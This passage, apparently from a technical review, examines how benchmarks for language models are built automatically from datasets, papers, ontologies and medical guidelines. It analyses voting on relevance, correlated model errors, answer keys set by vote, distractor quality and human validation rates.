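Units also cannot express exclusions. The description for the anatomy benchmark covers the identification, position and function of body parts, and excludes surgery and disease. But a question about a diseased heart can have the same tags as one about a healthy heart, and the few later votes on relevance are unlikely to catch such a question.

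### Sorting the candidates

The software puts questions that match more of the chosen units first. Among questions with the same number of matches, it prefers those whose matching units have a lower average rank. With the three units kept above, four questions might sort like this:

| Question | Matching units | Matches | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What forms when cyclopentadiene reacts with maleic anhydride? | cyclization, ring compound | 2 | 2.00 |
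| Why does naphthalene react faster with bromine than benzene does? | aromatic hydrocarbon, ring compound | 2 | 2.50 |
| Which way do the ends of hexatriene rotate when heat closes the ring? | cyclization | 1 | 1.33 |
| Which enzyme does aspirin inhibit? | ring compound | 1 | 2.67 |

The hexatriene question is what the chemist wants, since its answer depends on orbital symmetry. It still ranks below the naphthalene question, which is unrelated to pericyclic reactions but gets two matches for one idea.

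The sorting is also coarse. Ten units can form only 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, and all questions with the same combination tie. With 200,000 candidates, the average group of tied questions would contain at least 195. The published rule does not break these ties. If the software leaves tied questions in their original order, long stretches of the list could come from a single source dataset.

### Finding the cutoff

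Asking three models about each of 200,000 candidates would take 600,000 judgments. Gu and colleagues use a binary search instead. The models first judge the question in the middle of the list. If at least two of them call it relevant, the software keeps everything above it and moves to the middle of the lower half. Otherwise, it discards that question and everything below it, and moves to the middle of the upper half. Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so the search ends after about 18 steps, or 54 judgments.

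This takes very little computation, but one wrong vote near the start can make the search end far from the right position. If the first 150,000 candidates are relevant and the rest are not, the search should end near position 150,000. But if two models misjudge the question at position 100,000, the software discards the bottom half of the list, including about 50,000 relevant questions, and never returns to it.

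The search can go wrong even if every vote is correct, because it assumes that relevance falls steadily down the list, and Gu and colleagues concede that it does not. If 70% of the questions were relevant at every depth, the size of the pool would depend largely on chance. The first check would discard the bottom half of the list in 30% of cases, and the first two checks would discard at least three quarters of it in 9% of cases.

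Judging more questions at each step would solve this problem, but adding voters would not. If the models judged 20 neighbouring questions at each step and the software followed the majority, the search would take 18 × 20 × 3 = 1,080 judgments, less than 0.2% of the number needed to check every question.

The cutoff can also let through a very large number of questions. Gu and colleagues report that more than 200,000, over a tenth of the corpus, passed it in their experiments.

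### Why the first 100 questions do worse

An obvious alternative is to start at the top of the list and keep the first 100 questions that a majority of the models judges relevant. This greedy method doesn't depend on relevance falling steadily, and every question it keeps has passed a vote. Gu and colleagues tried it on five health subjects and compared the resulting rankings of ten models with those from expert-curated benchmarks. The figures are Spearman correlations:

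| Subject | First 100 relevant questions | SciCustom |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Human aging | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Medical genetics | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Anatomy | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Nutrition | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The greedy method did worse on all five, which is surprising because checking every question should produce a more relevant test. Gu and colleagues suggest that the questions at the top are standard textbook material that most models saw in training. If nearly every model answers them correctly, they can't separate strong models from weak ones.

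This is only a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't report how well the models scored on the greedy sets. If it is right, most of the ten models should score close to 100% on those sets. Random samples from further down the list should produce lower scores and better agreement with the experts. Replacing the questions that all ten models answer correctly should also improve the greedy sets. Showing that the questions are familiar rather than just easy would require a separate test, such as changing the molecules or numbers in them and seeing whether scores fall.

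The greedy method skips the procedure that SciCustom uses to pick its final 100 questions, which could also explain some or all of the difference. Another possible explanation is that, because of the ties, the first 100 questions share the same few tags and cover only a small part of the subject.

If Gu and colleagues are right, their sorting rule puts some of the least useful questions first, and SciCustom does well partly because it also uses questions that match the request less closely. A benchmark could then rank models much as experts do and still be less focused on the topic than its name implies.

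### Picking the final 100

SciCustom aims for 100 questions that resemble the whole remaining pool in difficulty and in quality of language. It measures difficulty by perplexity, which is how surprising an open-weight language model finds the reference answer after reading the question. For an answer with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ (words or pieces of words), the perplexity is

*H* = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | question, earlier tokens)).

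If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is a rough guide to difficulty. A correct answer in an unusual notation can have a high perplexity even if the chemistry is simple. A long chemical name can have a low perplexity because the rest is easy to predict from its first syllables. SciCustom also calculates perplexity before it turns open questions into multiple-choice ones, which can change their difficulty considerably. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with and without the answer options. Average accuracy was 66% with the options and 51% without.

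For quality, SciCustom uses the Flesch readability score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Higher scores mean easier reading. "Does heat or light close the ring?" scores 115, which counts as very easy to read, although answering it for a given molecule can require knowledge of orbital symmetry. "Is cyclopentadiene flammable?" scores −78 because one of its three words has six syllables. In chemistry, the score mainly measures how many compounds a question names and is a very weak indicator of whether the question is well written.

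This matters less than it might seem, because SciCustom tries to give the final 100 questions the same spread of scores as the pool rather than select the most readable ones. Matching the spread may help preserve the mix of ordinary prose and technical strings, but it cannot remove badly written questions.

The software compares the spreads using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two sets of equal size, this is the average gap between their sorted values. The sets {2, 4, 9} and {3, 4, 7} have gaps of 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1. SciCustom adds the distance for perplexity to the distance for readability and looks for a subset with a low total. The published formula does not rescale the two measures, so whichever varies more could dominate the total.

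There are too many possible subsets to check them all. Following a method called SubLIME, the software converts the questions into vectors and groups similar ones into clusters. It draws questions from each cluster to make 100 candidate subsets, and keeps the one with the lowest total distance. This subset should represent the pool well, including its faults, so if 30% of the pool is off-topic, roughly 30% of the final test probably will be too.

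### Removing one step at a time

Gu and colleagues tested the cutoff and the final selection separately. One variant of the system kept every candidate instead of applying the cutoff, and another replaced the final selection with a random sample. The complete system agreed better with the expert rankings than either variant did on all eleven chemistry and health subjects. If a step made no difference and the subjects were independent, the complete system would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of beating that step's variant on all eleven. The subjects aren't independent, because the same ten models appear in all of them, but a consistent result is still better evidence than one large gain.

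The benefit over random sampling is puzzling because a random sample of 100 questions already resembles its pool on average, so careful matching should mostly make the results more stable. Gu and colleagues do not report results from repeated random samples. Comparing the selected subset with twenty random samples per subject would show whether it is better than a typical one.

A third comparison kept the cutoff and the final selection but replaced the knowledge units with a vector search, which found candidates by comparing each question's vector with the requirement's. Averaging the reported results over the eleven subjects gives a Spearman correlation of −0.20 for vector search alone, 0.22 with the cutoff and final selection added, and 0.66 for the complete SciCustom system. The knowledge units therefore seem to contribute about as much as the two later steps combined, even with imperfect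 tags.

### When a majority beats a single model

A majority of three is right if all three voters are right or exactly two are. If each voter is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

Voting thus nearly halves the error rate, from 20% to 10.4%. But if all three models always make the same errors, the error rate stays at 20%.

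Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, whereas wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

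Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the most common answer of 100 people as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. For *k* voters with an average correlation φ, the equivalent number of independent voters is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

which comes to about 2.2 for the nine models. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent voters.

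Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from the same three companies as SciCustom's voters. The correlations between these three models were 0.59, 0.60 and 0.52. By the same formula, the three models together count as about 1.4 independent votes. Gu and colleagues used newer models for a different task, so this is only a rough guide to their panel.

To see how such correlations affect a vote, suppose all three voters are right or wrong together on a fraction ρ of questions and err independently on the rest. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.8ρ + 0.896(1 − ρ).

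| Error correlation | Source of the figure | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | independent errors | 89.6% |
| 0.25 | Chen, 52 models on GPQA-Diamond | 87.2% |
| 0.38 | Chen, 15 models on MMLU-Pro | 86.0% |
| 0.57 | Kohli, the three models above | 84.1% |
| 1 | identical errors | 80.0% |

The assumption matters because the correlation between pairs of voters does not determine how often a majority of three is wrong. At a correlation of 0.4, any two of these voters are both wrong on 10.4% of questions. If the third is always wrong on those questions too, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. But if each pair tends to fail on different questions, the majority can be wrong on up to 29.6%, which is worse than a single voter. Chen proves more generally that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often they all fail together.

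Adding more voters doesn't remove shared errors either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a model in which every voter's error depends partly on a common hidden factor. With unlimited voters of accuracy α, the majority still has an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that produce the errors. For voters who are right 80% of the time and a ρ of 0.5, the error rate never falls below about 12%.

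A vote often fails to beat the best model in the group. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 10 percentage points below the best of the three on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on an easier mix of tests, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models reached 84.3%, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same distractor. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

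Voting works better when the models are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. In Chen's comparison, combining three answers from different but similarly accurate models beat combining three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five models whose answers to unrelated prompts differed in structure, measured by how poorly the answers compressed together. Their majority votes were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability.

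Choosing models from different families is not enough to stop them from accepting the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activity. They found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because that share also depends on how often each model errs.

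Most of these comparisons are somewhat unfair to voting, because identifying the best single model requires an answer key, which someone building a test in a new field doesn't have. In that case, a vote among strong models is a reasonable protection against relying on a weak one, but three matching votes are much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

### Answer keys decided by vote

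SciCustom takes its answers from existing datasets, so a bad vote on relevance adds an off-topic question but does not create a wrong answer key. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses votes to set the key itself. Its 8,598 conversations cover 20 fields, and each conversation combines up to four of them. Language models write the questions from seed questions in public datasets. For each of the 14,436 multiple-choice questions, the key is the majority answer from three model votes. The voting prompt asks for only an option letter, so the voters cannot write out their reasoning. For other questions, the benchmark stores three reference answers.

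The builders also delete questions on which the models' answers differ widely. This removes many ambiguous questions, but also some clear, difficult ones. It keeps any question on which the models make the same mistake. If three models were each right 80% of the time, erred independently and chose at random among three distractors when wrong, only about 0.2% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. But when all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

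Wrong keys can lower scores and distort rankings. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, while a model that shares all the voters' mistakes could score 100%. Kim and colleagues observed a similar distortion when they used single models' answers as keys. Models weaker than the one that set the key scored too high, and stronger models scored too low. Using several models might reduce any one model's advantage, but it cannot correct errors that they share.

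Open questions are even riskier, because the correct answer may not be among those the models propose. In Chen's comparison, at least one model answered each GPQA-Diamond question correctly when given options. Without options, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions, so a vote among them could not have produced a correct answer key for those 10.

Gong and colleagues had six doctoral students check half of XDomainBench by hand. The students found problems in 0.4% of the samples, and the team used these cases to screen the other half. The low rate suggests that obvious faults are rare, and the seed questions may have been easy enough for the voting models to answer reliably. But if the students divided the work equally, each checked about 700 conversations of roughly six questions, and a plausible wrong answer is easy to miss at that volume. The team does not report having specialists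 answer a sample of questions without seeing the answer key, which would have been a stronger check.

Oddly, GPT-5.2 had a recall of 30.8% on single-field conversations with fixed answers, while the much older Mixtral-8x7B had 56.4%. Recall is the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the model's answer, which favours long answers. On the F1 score, which also penalises extra tokens, the two models were almost level at 22.0% and 22.4%. The scoring rule can evidently change the ranking even when the answer keys stay the same.

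The released data include all three votes for each multiple-choice question, so users can drop the questions with a two-to-one vote and see whether the ranking changes. Finding errors that all three voters share would still require people who know the subject.

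## Writing questions and answer options from papers

When a language model writes a question from a paper, anyone can check the answer key against the source passage, which isn't possible when the key is decided by vote. But the model can still misread the passage, and for a multiple-choice question it also has to invent the distractors.

### From passage to question

Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, describe open-source software that turns any collection of documents into a test. Suppose a chemist gives it a paper containing this invented passage:

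> Furan 3 and maleic anhydride gave mainly the endo adduct at 0 °C and mainly the exo adduct at 40 °C. We attribute this change to reversal of the addition, which lets the more stable exo adduct accumulate.

This is a Diels–Alder reaction, and its product has two forms, the endo and exo adducts. They have the same atoms and bonds, but one part of the molecule points in a different direction.

YourBench first converts the paper to plain text, using a vision model to describe any images. It then splits the text into chunks by comparing vectors of neighbouring sentences. Once a chunk has reached a minimum length, it ends if the next sentence is too different in meaning or would make the chunk too long. The three sentences above would probably stay together, but the drawing that shows what "furan 3" is would probably be elsewhere in the paper.

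Chunking loses context, so a language model also writes a summary of the whole document, typically three to five sentences long. Several models from different companies then receive the summary and the chunk. Each model writes questions, varying the number to suit the chunk, and gives each question an answer and one or more supporting quotations copied from the chunk. For questions that should draw on several parts of a document, the program picks chunks at random and joins them.

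The next step checks the quotations. For each one, the program finds the most similar stretch of the chunk and calculates

score = 2 × matching characters / (length of quotation + length of stretch).

An exact copy scores 1. The program averages the scores of an item's quotations and keeps the item if the average is above 0.85. The tolerance allows for stray spaces and small copying errors. Here is how five invented items would fare:

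| Question | Answer | Quotation | Score | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which adduct of furan 3 predominates at 40 °C? | exo | "At 40 °C, the exo adduct predominated." | 1.00 | yes |
| Which adduct of furan 3 predominates at 40 °C? | endo | "At 40 °C, furan 3 and maleic anhydride gave mainly the endo adduct." | 0.99 | no |
| Which adduct of furan 3 forms faster? | exo | "the exo adduct predominated" | 1.00 | no |
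| Why does warming favour the exo adduct? | The addition reverses. | "We attribute this change to reversal of the addition" | 1.00 | perhaps |
| Which adduct is more stable? | exo | "Exo was found to be the lower-energy product." | well below 0.85 | yes |

The filter would keep the first four items and remove the fifth.

The last step before scoring is to merge repeated questions. Several models will probably generate a question about which adduct predominates at 40 °C, in slightly different words. The program turns the questions into vectors and groups those with a cosine similarity above 0.9, meaning that the vectors point in nearly the same direction. It keeps one question from each group and weights it by the size of the group. If four models generated the 40 °C question, it counts four times as much as a question that only one model generated.

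The weights favour topics that appear in several models' questions. These topics may come from the paper's main finding, or just from the sentence that was easiest to turn into a question. If the surviving question has the wrong answer marked as correct, that error also counts four times. Grouping by wording can also remove questions that aren't duplicates. "Which adduct predominates at 0 °C?" differs from the 40 °C question by one character and has the opposite answer, but the program could easily group the two together and delete one.

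YourBench produces open-ended questions by default, and a panel of language models compares the answers of two tested models with the stored answer. Shashidhar and colleagues changed the prompt to produce multiple-choice tests, such as their imitation of seven subjects from the MMLU benchmark.

### What a matching quotation proves

A high score means that the chunk contains text very close to the quotation, but the answer may still be wrong. The score is useful because it catches models that invent their evidence and gives a human checker the right sentence to read.

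The second item in the table passes because the misquotation differs from the original by only one character. A difference that small can reverse the meaning, as with the spelling tolerance in the test of SciCustom's tagger. Requiring numbers and negations to match exactly would be an easy improvement.

The quotation in the third item is exact, but the answer is false. The passage implies that the endo adduct forms faster and that the exo adduct builds up later because it is more stable. The writing model used the amount of a product as a measure of how fast it forms, an error that comparing strings cannot detect.

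One of the rejected items that Shashidhar and colleagues publish has the same fault. It was based on a news report about a committee that heard testimony about a baby's death at a daycare centre while considering a bill to relax staffing rules. The question asked how the death had influenced the testimony. The stored answer was that it moved the committee members and strengthened the opposition to the bill. The quotation about the death is genuine but mentions neither effect, and the committee passed the bill by five votes to four.

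The fourth item presents an interpretation from the paper ("we attribute") as a fact. Papers contain many such explanations, and some turn out to be wrong, so even an answer key that faithfully follows a paper can be no more reliable than the paper itself.

The filter can also reject an item with a correct answer. It rejects the fifth item because the model paraphrased its evidence instead of copying it. By contrast, it would have accepted a published example in which a model correctly answered that a woman had four children but quoted the sentence after the one containing the answer. The quotation was genuine, but the human checkers rejected the item.

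Detecting the false answers requires judging whether the quotation implies each answer. A second language model could do this cheaply, but it might make the same mistake as the first.

### What newer pipelines add

YourBench works on any kind of document. Three later systems concentrate on research papers, and each addresses a different weakness.

In *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale*, Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues (2025) at Argonne National Laboratory applied the basic method to 14,115 papers and 8,433 abstracts on cancer and radiation biology, which they split into 173,318 chunks. GPT-4.1 summarised and expanded each chunk, then wrote one question with seven options. A second prompt scored each question from 1 to 10 for clarity, accuracy, plausible distractors and educational value. Only about 16,680 questions, fewer than one in ten, reached the threshold of 7. The dataset includes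 each question's source text and the location of the paper, so users can check the answer.

The high rejection rate is not strong evidence that the remaining answer keys are correct. One score covers four qualities, so a clear and instructive question with a wrong key might still get a 7. The expansion step also lets GPT-4.1 add facts from its training that the stored source text cannot confirm.

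Imran and Solanky (2026), in *ResearchQA*, wanted questions that require more than one passage to answer. YourBench joins random chunks, which may be unrelated. For ResearchQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to name at least two sections of the paper, quote evidence from each, and explain in a sentence how the pieces connect. Suppose the methods section of the furan paper said that the reaction ran for one hour at 0 °C and for 24 hours at 40 °C. A good question would ask whether the results show that temperature alone changed the product. The answer is no, because the warmer reaction also had more time to reverse. A reader would have to combine the methods and results to notice this.

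Requiring two quotations does not guarantee that the question needs both. A simple test would be to give a model only one of the two sections and see whether it can answer. Imran and Solanky do not report this test, but they found that the eight models they compared differed most on the multi-section questions. Judging by the scores, this comparison appears to have used only about 24 such questions, from a sample of 100.

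ResearchQA has 6,211 open questions from 494 papers, and some of them rest on a false premise. An example for the furan paper could be "How strongly did ultraviolet light favour the exo adduct?", although nobody had tried it. The model should point out the false premise. The first scoring rule accepted only quotations from a prepared list and marked many correct refusals as wrong. When Imran and Solanky accepted any genuine quotation instead, scores rose by about 65 percentage points with no change in the models' answers. The new rule may be too lenient, because a model that accepts the false premise gets full credit as long as its quotations are real.

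For *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) took the correct answers from explanations that chemists had published. Each item shows a molecule or reaction, states an observed effect and offers four explanations for it. Chen and colleagues extracted 24,302 drawings of structures from about 5,000 papers. Their software found text about 9,670 of these, but only 1,264 had a passage that explained how a structural feature caused an effect. After a final quality check, 1,180 items from 383 papers remained.

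GPT-5.1 divided each explanation into an effect, a feature and a mechanism. For example, a compound resists oxidation (effect) because bulky tert-butyl groups (feature) shield its reactive OH group (mechanism). The model then wrote the question from the effect alone, so that the wording could not give away the answer. It wrote the correct option from the feature and mechanism, and was instructed not to add a mechanism that was not in the paper.

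This makes it harder for the model that writes the questions to invent an answer key, but it also limits the test to what chemists explain in their papers. Only 51 of the 1,180 items are about why a reaction needs particular conditions, because papers rarely explain this.

ChemLitQA, from 2025, is an earlier and less automated set of chemistry questions built from papers. Chen and colleagues list it as a semi-automatically built set of 1,411 text-only questions with answers written by a language model.

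### How distractors fail

The simplest way to get distractors is to ask a language model for them. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) gave five language models a question and its correct answer and asked for a specific number of "good distractors". In about 0.5% of cases, a model returned the wrong number, repeated a distractor or included the correct answer, and the program tried again.

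That check catches only obvious duplicates. For example, if a question asks which reaction is pericyclic and the key is the Diels–Alder reaction, "photosynthesis" is a poor distractor because anyone could rule it out. "The Cope rearrangement" is more plausible, but it is also pericyclic, so the question would have two right answers and one of them would be marked wrong. Asking for more plausible distractors makes them harder to rule out but also more likely to be correct. If the options come from an ontology, a reasoner can sometimes prove that a distractor is false, but a model working from a paper has no such proof.

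ChemExplain's distractors are plausible because each names another real feature of the same molecule and gives a believable mechanism for the same effect. The options must also sound equally confident, so that cautious wording such as "may partly contribute" does not reveal the wrong ones. But several features of a molecule can contribute to one effect, so a second option is likely to be defensible. A language model screened the 1,264 candidates for this and other faults and rejected 84. In a sample of 60 rejected items, ambiguity was the main fault in 20%, usually because another option was equally defensible.

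Gu and colleagues checked the distractors that SciCustom adds to its selected questions by having Claude Opus 4.6 rate 500 items. The model gave the distractors an average of 8.7 out of 10 for being hard to eliminate from superficial clues and 7.9 for scientific plausibility. When it was then given only the options and a simplified question, without the scientific context, its accuracy fell to 22%, which they describe as close to random guessing.

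The result is good evidence that the options contain few giveaways, such as a correct answer that is always the longest. It doesn't show that the distractors are wrong, because a model would also match the key only about 25% of the time if all four options of every item were equally correct. The low score could also mean that the simplified questions left out information needed to answer them.

Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test, removing only the picture of the molecule and leaving the question and options unchanged. The accuracy of three leading models fell from 74.0–78.5% to 20.5–24.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The options alone therefore gave these models almost no help.

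Other generated tests may be easier to answer correctly without the knowledge they are meant to test. Random guessing would score 14% on the seven-option questions from Argonne, but Gokdemir and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 83.0% without access to the papers. On an expert-written exam in the same field, it scored 66.5%, or 75.7% on the questions that needed no mathematics. The generated questions may cover better-known facts, or their distractors may be weak. Testing the model with only the answer options would help distinguish between these explanations.

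Using several models to write distractors adds less variety than one might expect. Zotos and colleagues compared distractors from five models with those that people had written for the same questions. The models often produced exactly the same distractors as each other, but rarely the same ones as people. Experienced teachers know from marking exams which mistakes students make, whereas a model seems more likely to offer the most obvious related terms, so a test with model-written distractors could miss common misconceptions.

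Distractors can also give away the answer by being too obscure. Zotos and colleagues measured how common each option's subject is in Wikipedia, without looking at the question. They retrieved the five passages closest in meaning to all the options together, and assigned each passage to the single option it most resembled. Always picking the option with the most passages gave these scores on SciQ, a set of school science questions with four options:

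| Who wrote the distractors | Score from picking the most common option |
|---|---|
| People | 34.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 38.7% |
| Qwen3, 80 billion parameters | 39.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 20.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 19.4% |

With Qwen's distractors, this strategy beats random guessing by 14 points, and the larger model is no better than the small one. Gemma and GPT-OSS have the opposite bias, with distractors that tend to be more common than the correct answer. The results were less consistent on three sets of university exam questions, so the bias depends on the subject as well as the model. Benchmark builders can at least measure the bias before releasing a test.

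### What human checkers found

Shashidhar and colleagues ran the largest human check of generated items among these projects. Twenty trained annotators judged 2,000 questions, with three ratings for each. A question counted as valid if most of its raters found it clear, sensible and answerable from the source text. After automatic filtering, about 85% of the questions were valid on average.

Agreement between raters was 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects the share of matching ratings for the matches expected by chance. If 85% of all ratings were "valid", chance agreement would be 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, and an AC1 of 0.71 would mean that two raters agreed on about 78% of questions. They would have disagreed on more than a fifth, even though the documents were mostly news, government and business texts rather than specialised science.

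The item about the four children shows that an invalid item can have a correct key. A valid item can also have a wrong key, because whether the key was true was not a separate criterion. For example, one item that passed was about a man who had disarmed a robber in a juice shop. According to the stored answer, he had given the community a stronger sense of security. The evidence given is that a young employee's parents would let her return to work only if he was around, which suggests that they felt less safe.

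The raters could also see the source text. They passed "How will applicants be contacted regarding updates or decisions about their scholarship application?" as valid, but a reader without the document cannot tell which scholarship it means. The question about furan 3 has the same problem. The prompt calls for questions that stand on their own, but this check did not test for that. The 85% therefore applies best to tests that supply the document, and could be much too high for tests of what a model already knows.

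Validity also varied with the model that wrote the questions. Those by o3-mini were valid 96% of the time but had a diversity score of only 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those by Qwen2.5-32B were valid 81% of the time and scored 0.93 for diversity, and those by DeepSeek-V3 were valid 90% of the time and scored 0.90. Choosing the model with the fewest invalid questions could therefore produce a test with little variety. The 2,000 questions were split among 26 models, so each estimate of validity is based on about 77 questions and has a standard error of around four percentage points. Only the larger differences in validity are informative.

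Gu and colleagues checked SciCustom on a much smaller scale. Three Master's students rated 50 chemistry items, none of them originally multiple-choice, for relevance and correctness. They judged 70% of the items relevant and gave an average correctness score of 0.92. An item failed on relevance if it was off-topic or so general that a layperson could answer it. It failed on correctness if its science was wrong or if another option was clearly better than the key, so the correctness check covers the risk of a second right answer.

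With 50 items, a score of 92% for correctness is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 97%, and a score of 70% for relevance with a true rate from about 56% to 81%. If correctness and relevance are unrelated, about 64% of the items are both correct and relevant. Gu and colleagues regard the scores as confirming that the pipeline is reliable. That seems too generous, because at these rates a test of 100 questions would contain about eight that are faulty and 30 that do not properly belong to the topic.

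For ChemExplain, eight chemists each answered 600 items before seeing what the paper said. This tests the answer keys more strictly, because a checker who has already seen the keyed answer can easily be persuaded that it is right. At least five of the eight chose the keyed answer on 94.0% of the items, although individual chemists averaged only 73.3%.

If a distractor were also right, the experts who missed the key should tend to choose that distractor. On 414 items, two or three experts missed the key, and on 321 of these they did not all choose the same distractor. Random choices among the three distractors would produce almost exactly that number. The experts' mistakes therefore look like guesses, so Chen and colleagues have good reason to trust most of their keys. The 36 items on which fewer than five experts chose the key are worth rechecking.

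ResearchQA has had no comparable check. Imran and Solanky looked at individual items during development, but they say nobody has independently validated a sample.

### How a few wrong keys reorder strong models

Suppose two strong models take a 100-item test in which eight answer keys are wrong, the rate that SciCustom's human check would suggest. Model A is better at chemistry, but model B makes some of the same mistakes that produced the wrong keys.

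| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 92 sound items | 83 | 81 |
| Correct answers on the 8 items with wrong keys | 7 | 4 |
| **Total correct** | **90** | **85** |
| Answers that match the 8 wrong keys | 0 | 4 |
| **Score on the test** | **83** | **85** |

Model A gives five more correct answers than model B but scores two points lower because of the faulty items. It answers seven of these correctly and gets no credit for them. Model B loses four points for correct answers but gains four for making the same mistakes as the question writer. If its mistakes had been different, model B would have scored 81 and model A would have ranked first.

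A much weaker model that scored 60 would stay in third place either way. Wrong answer keys distort a ranking most at the top, where models make few errors of their own and the gaps between them are small. On ChemExplain, the first and third models are 0.6 percentage points apart, or seven of the 1,180 items. Chen and colleagues rightly treat the top three as tied.

Checking every key takes a lot of work, but a user who only wants to choose between two models needs to check only the items that the models answered differently. When both give the same answer, they get the same score on that item whether or not the key is right, so it can't affect which one leads. In the example, model A missed 17 keys and model B missed 15, so their answers differ on at most 32 items. A chemist could check those in an afternoon.

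## Deriving questions from ontologies and medical guidelines

When a question is derived from an ontology, the ontology supplies the correct answer. Wrong answer options (distractors) are harder to find, because ontologies rarely record which statements are false.

### Facts and codes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, turned facts from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) into 3,000 true-or-false items. UMLS combines many medical vocabularies and holds more than 3.8 million concepts and 78 million relations. Each relation is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as a drug, "is contraindicated for" and a disease. To find triples worth testing, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pick out medical terms in existing question sets, then looked those terms up in UMLS. A language model then wrote a sentence template for each of about 200 predicates, and experts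 checked the templates.

Each triple gives one true statement and three false ones. To make a false statement, the program replaces the object with a random one of the same type, such as another disease. The result can be true by accident, so the program checks it against the facts the team extracted for this dataset and replaces it if it matches one. A match occurred less than 1% of the time. This is only mildly reassuring, because a true statement missing from those facts still passes as false.

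Some of the answer keys depend on a classification convention. For example, GPT-4o-mini answered "false" to the statement that the gastrointestinal tract is the primary site of a certain benign bile duct tumour, which the key marks as true. Many anatomists would place the bile ducts in the biliary system instead, so the model's answer may reflect a different classification rather than an error about anatomy.

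Because three quarters of the statements are false, a model that always answers "false" scores 75%, which is more than the Llama 3 models' average of 68%. OpenAI's GPT models averaged 83% and the Claude 3 models 77%, but if true and false statements counted equally as groups, the averages would be 78.5% and 77.5%. Most of the GPT models' lead came from answering "false" more often.

Questions built from medical codes have more certain answer keys. For *MedConceptsQA*, Ben Shoham and Rappoport (2024) generated over 800,000 items from five coding systems for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. Each item gives a code and four descriptions. In one item, the code is B05BB04, which stands for electrolytes in combination with other drugs. One distractor describes intravenous solutions in general, a broader heading that also covers this drug, but it is wrong because only the description of that exact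 code is correct.

The program sets difficulty by varying the distance between codes in the hierarchy. Easy distractors come from anywhere in the system, medium ones from three to five links away, and hard ones from two links away. On one set of diagnosis codes, GPT-4 scored 95% on the easy items, 65% on the medium ones and 47% on the hard ones, so distance had roughly the intended effect on that model.

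The benchmark mostly tests memory for codes, although Ben Shoham and Rappoport describe it as a test of understanding and reasoning. A doctor can treat a strained biceps without knowing that its code is S46.211D. More than half of the items come from a single system, the ICD-10 procedure codes. Several models trained on medical text scored close to 25%, the level of random guessing, even on easy items. One of them, Meditron-70B, chose option B nearly every time on the easy diagnosis items, which suggests that it had trouble with the multiple-choice format as well as the codes.

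### A childhood-illness guideline as a graph

Clinical guidelines are closer than ontologies to what health workers need to know. In *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025) generated questions from the World Health Organization's 80-page handbook on childhood illness. They first had to turn the handbook into a graph, with 213 nodes for conditions, symptoms, treatments, follow-up times and levels of severity, and links such as "this symptom indicates this condition".

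Software and language models failed to extract the links reliably because much of the handbook's logic is in colours and branching flowcharts. One of the researchers, a doctor with paediatric training and more than 15 years of practice, built the graph by hand. A program then generated 432 multiple-choice items from it. For each item, the program follows a link, puts the two nodes it connects into one of four templates, adds a suitable age for the child and draws three distractors.

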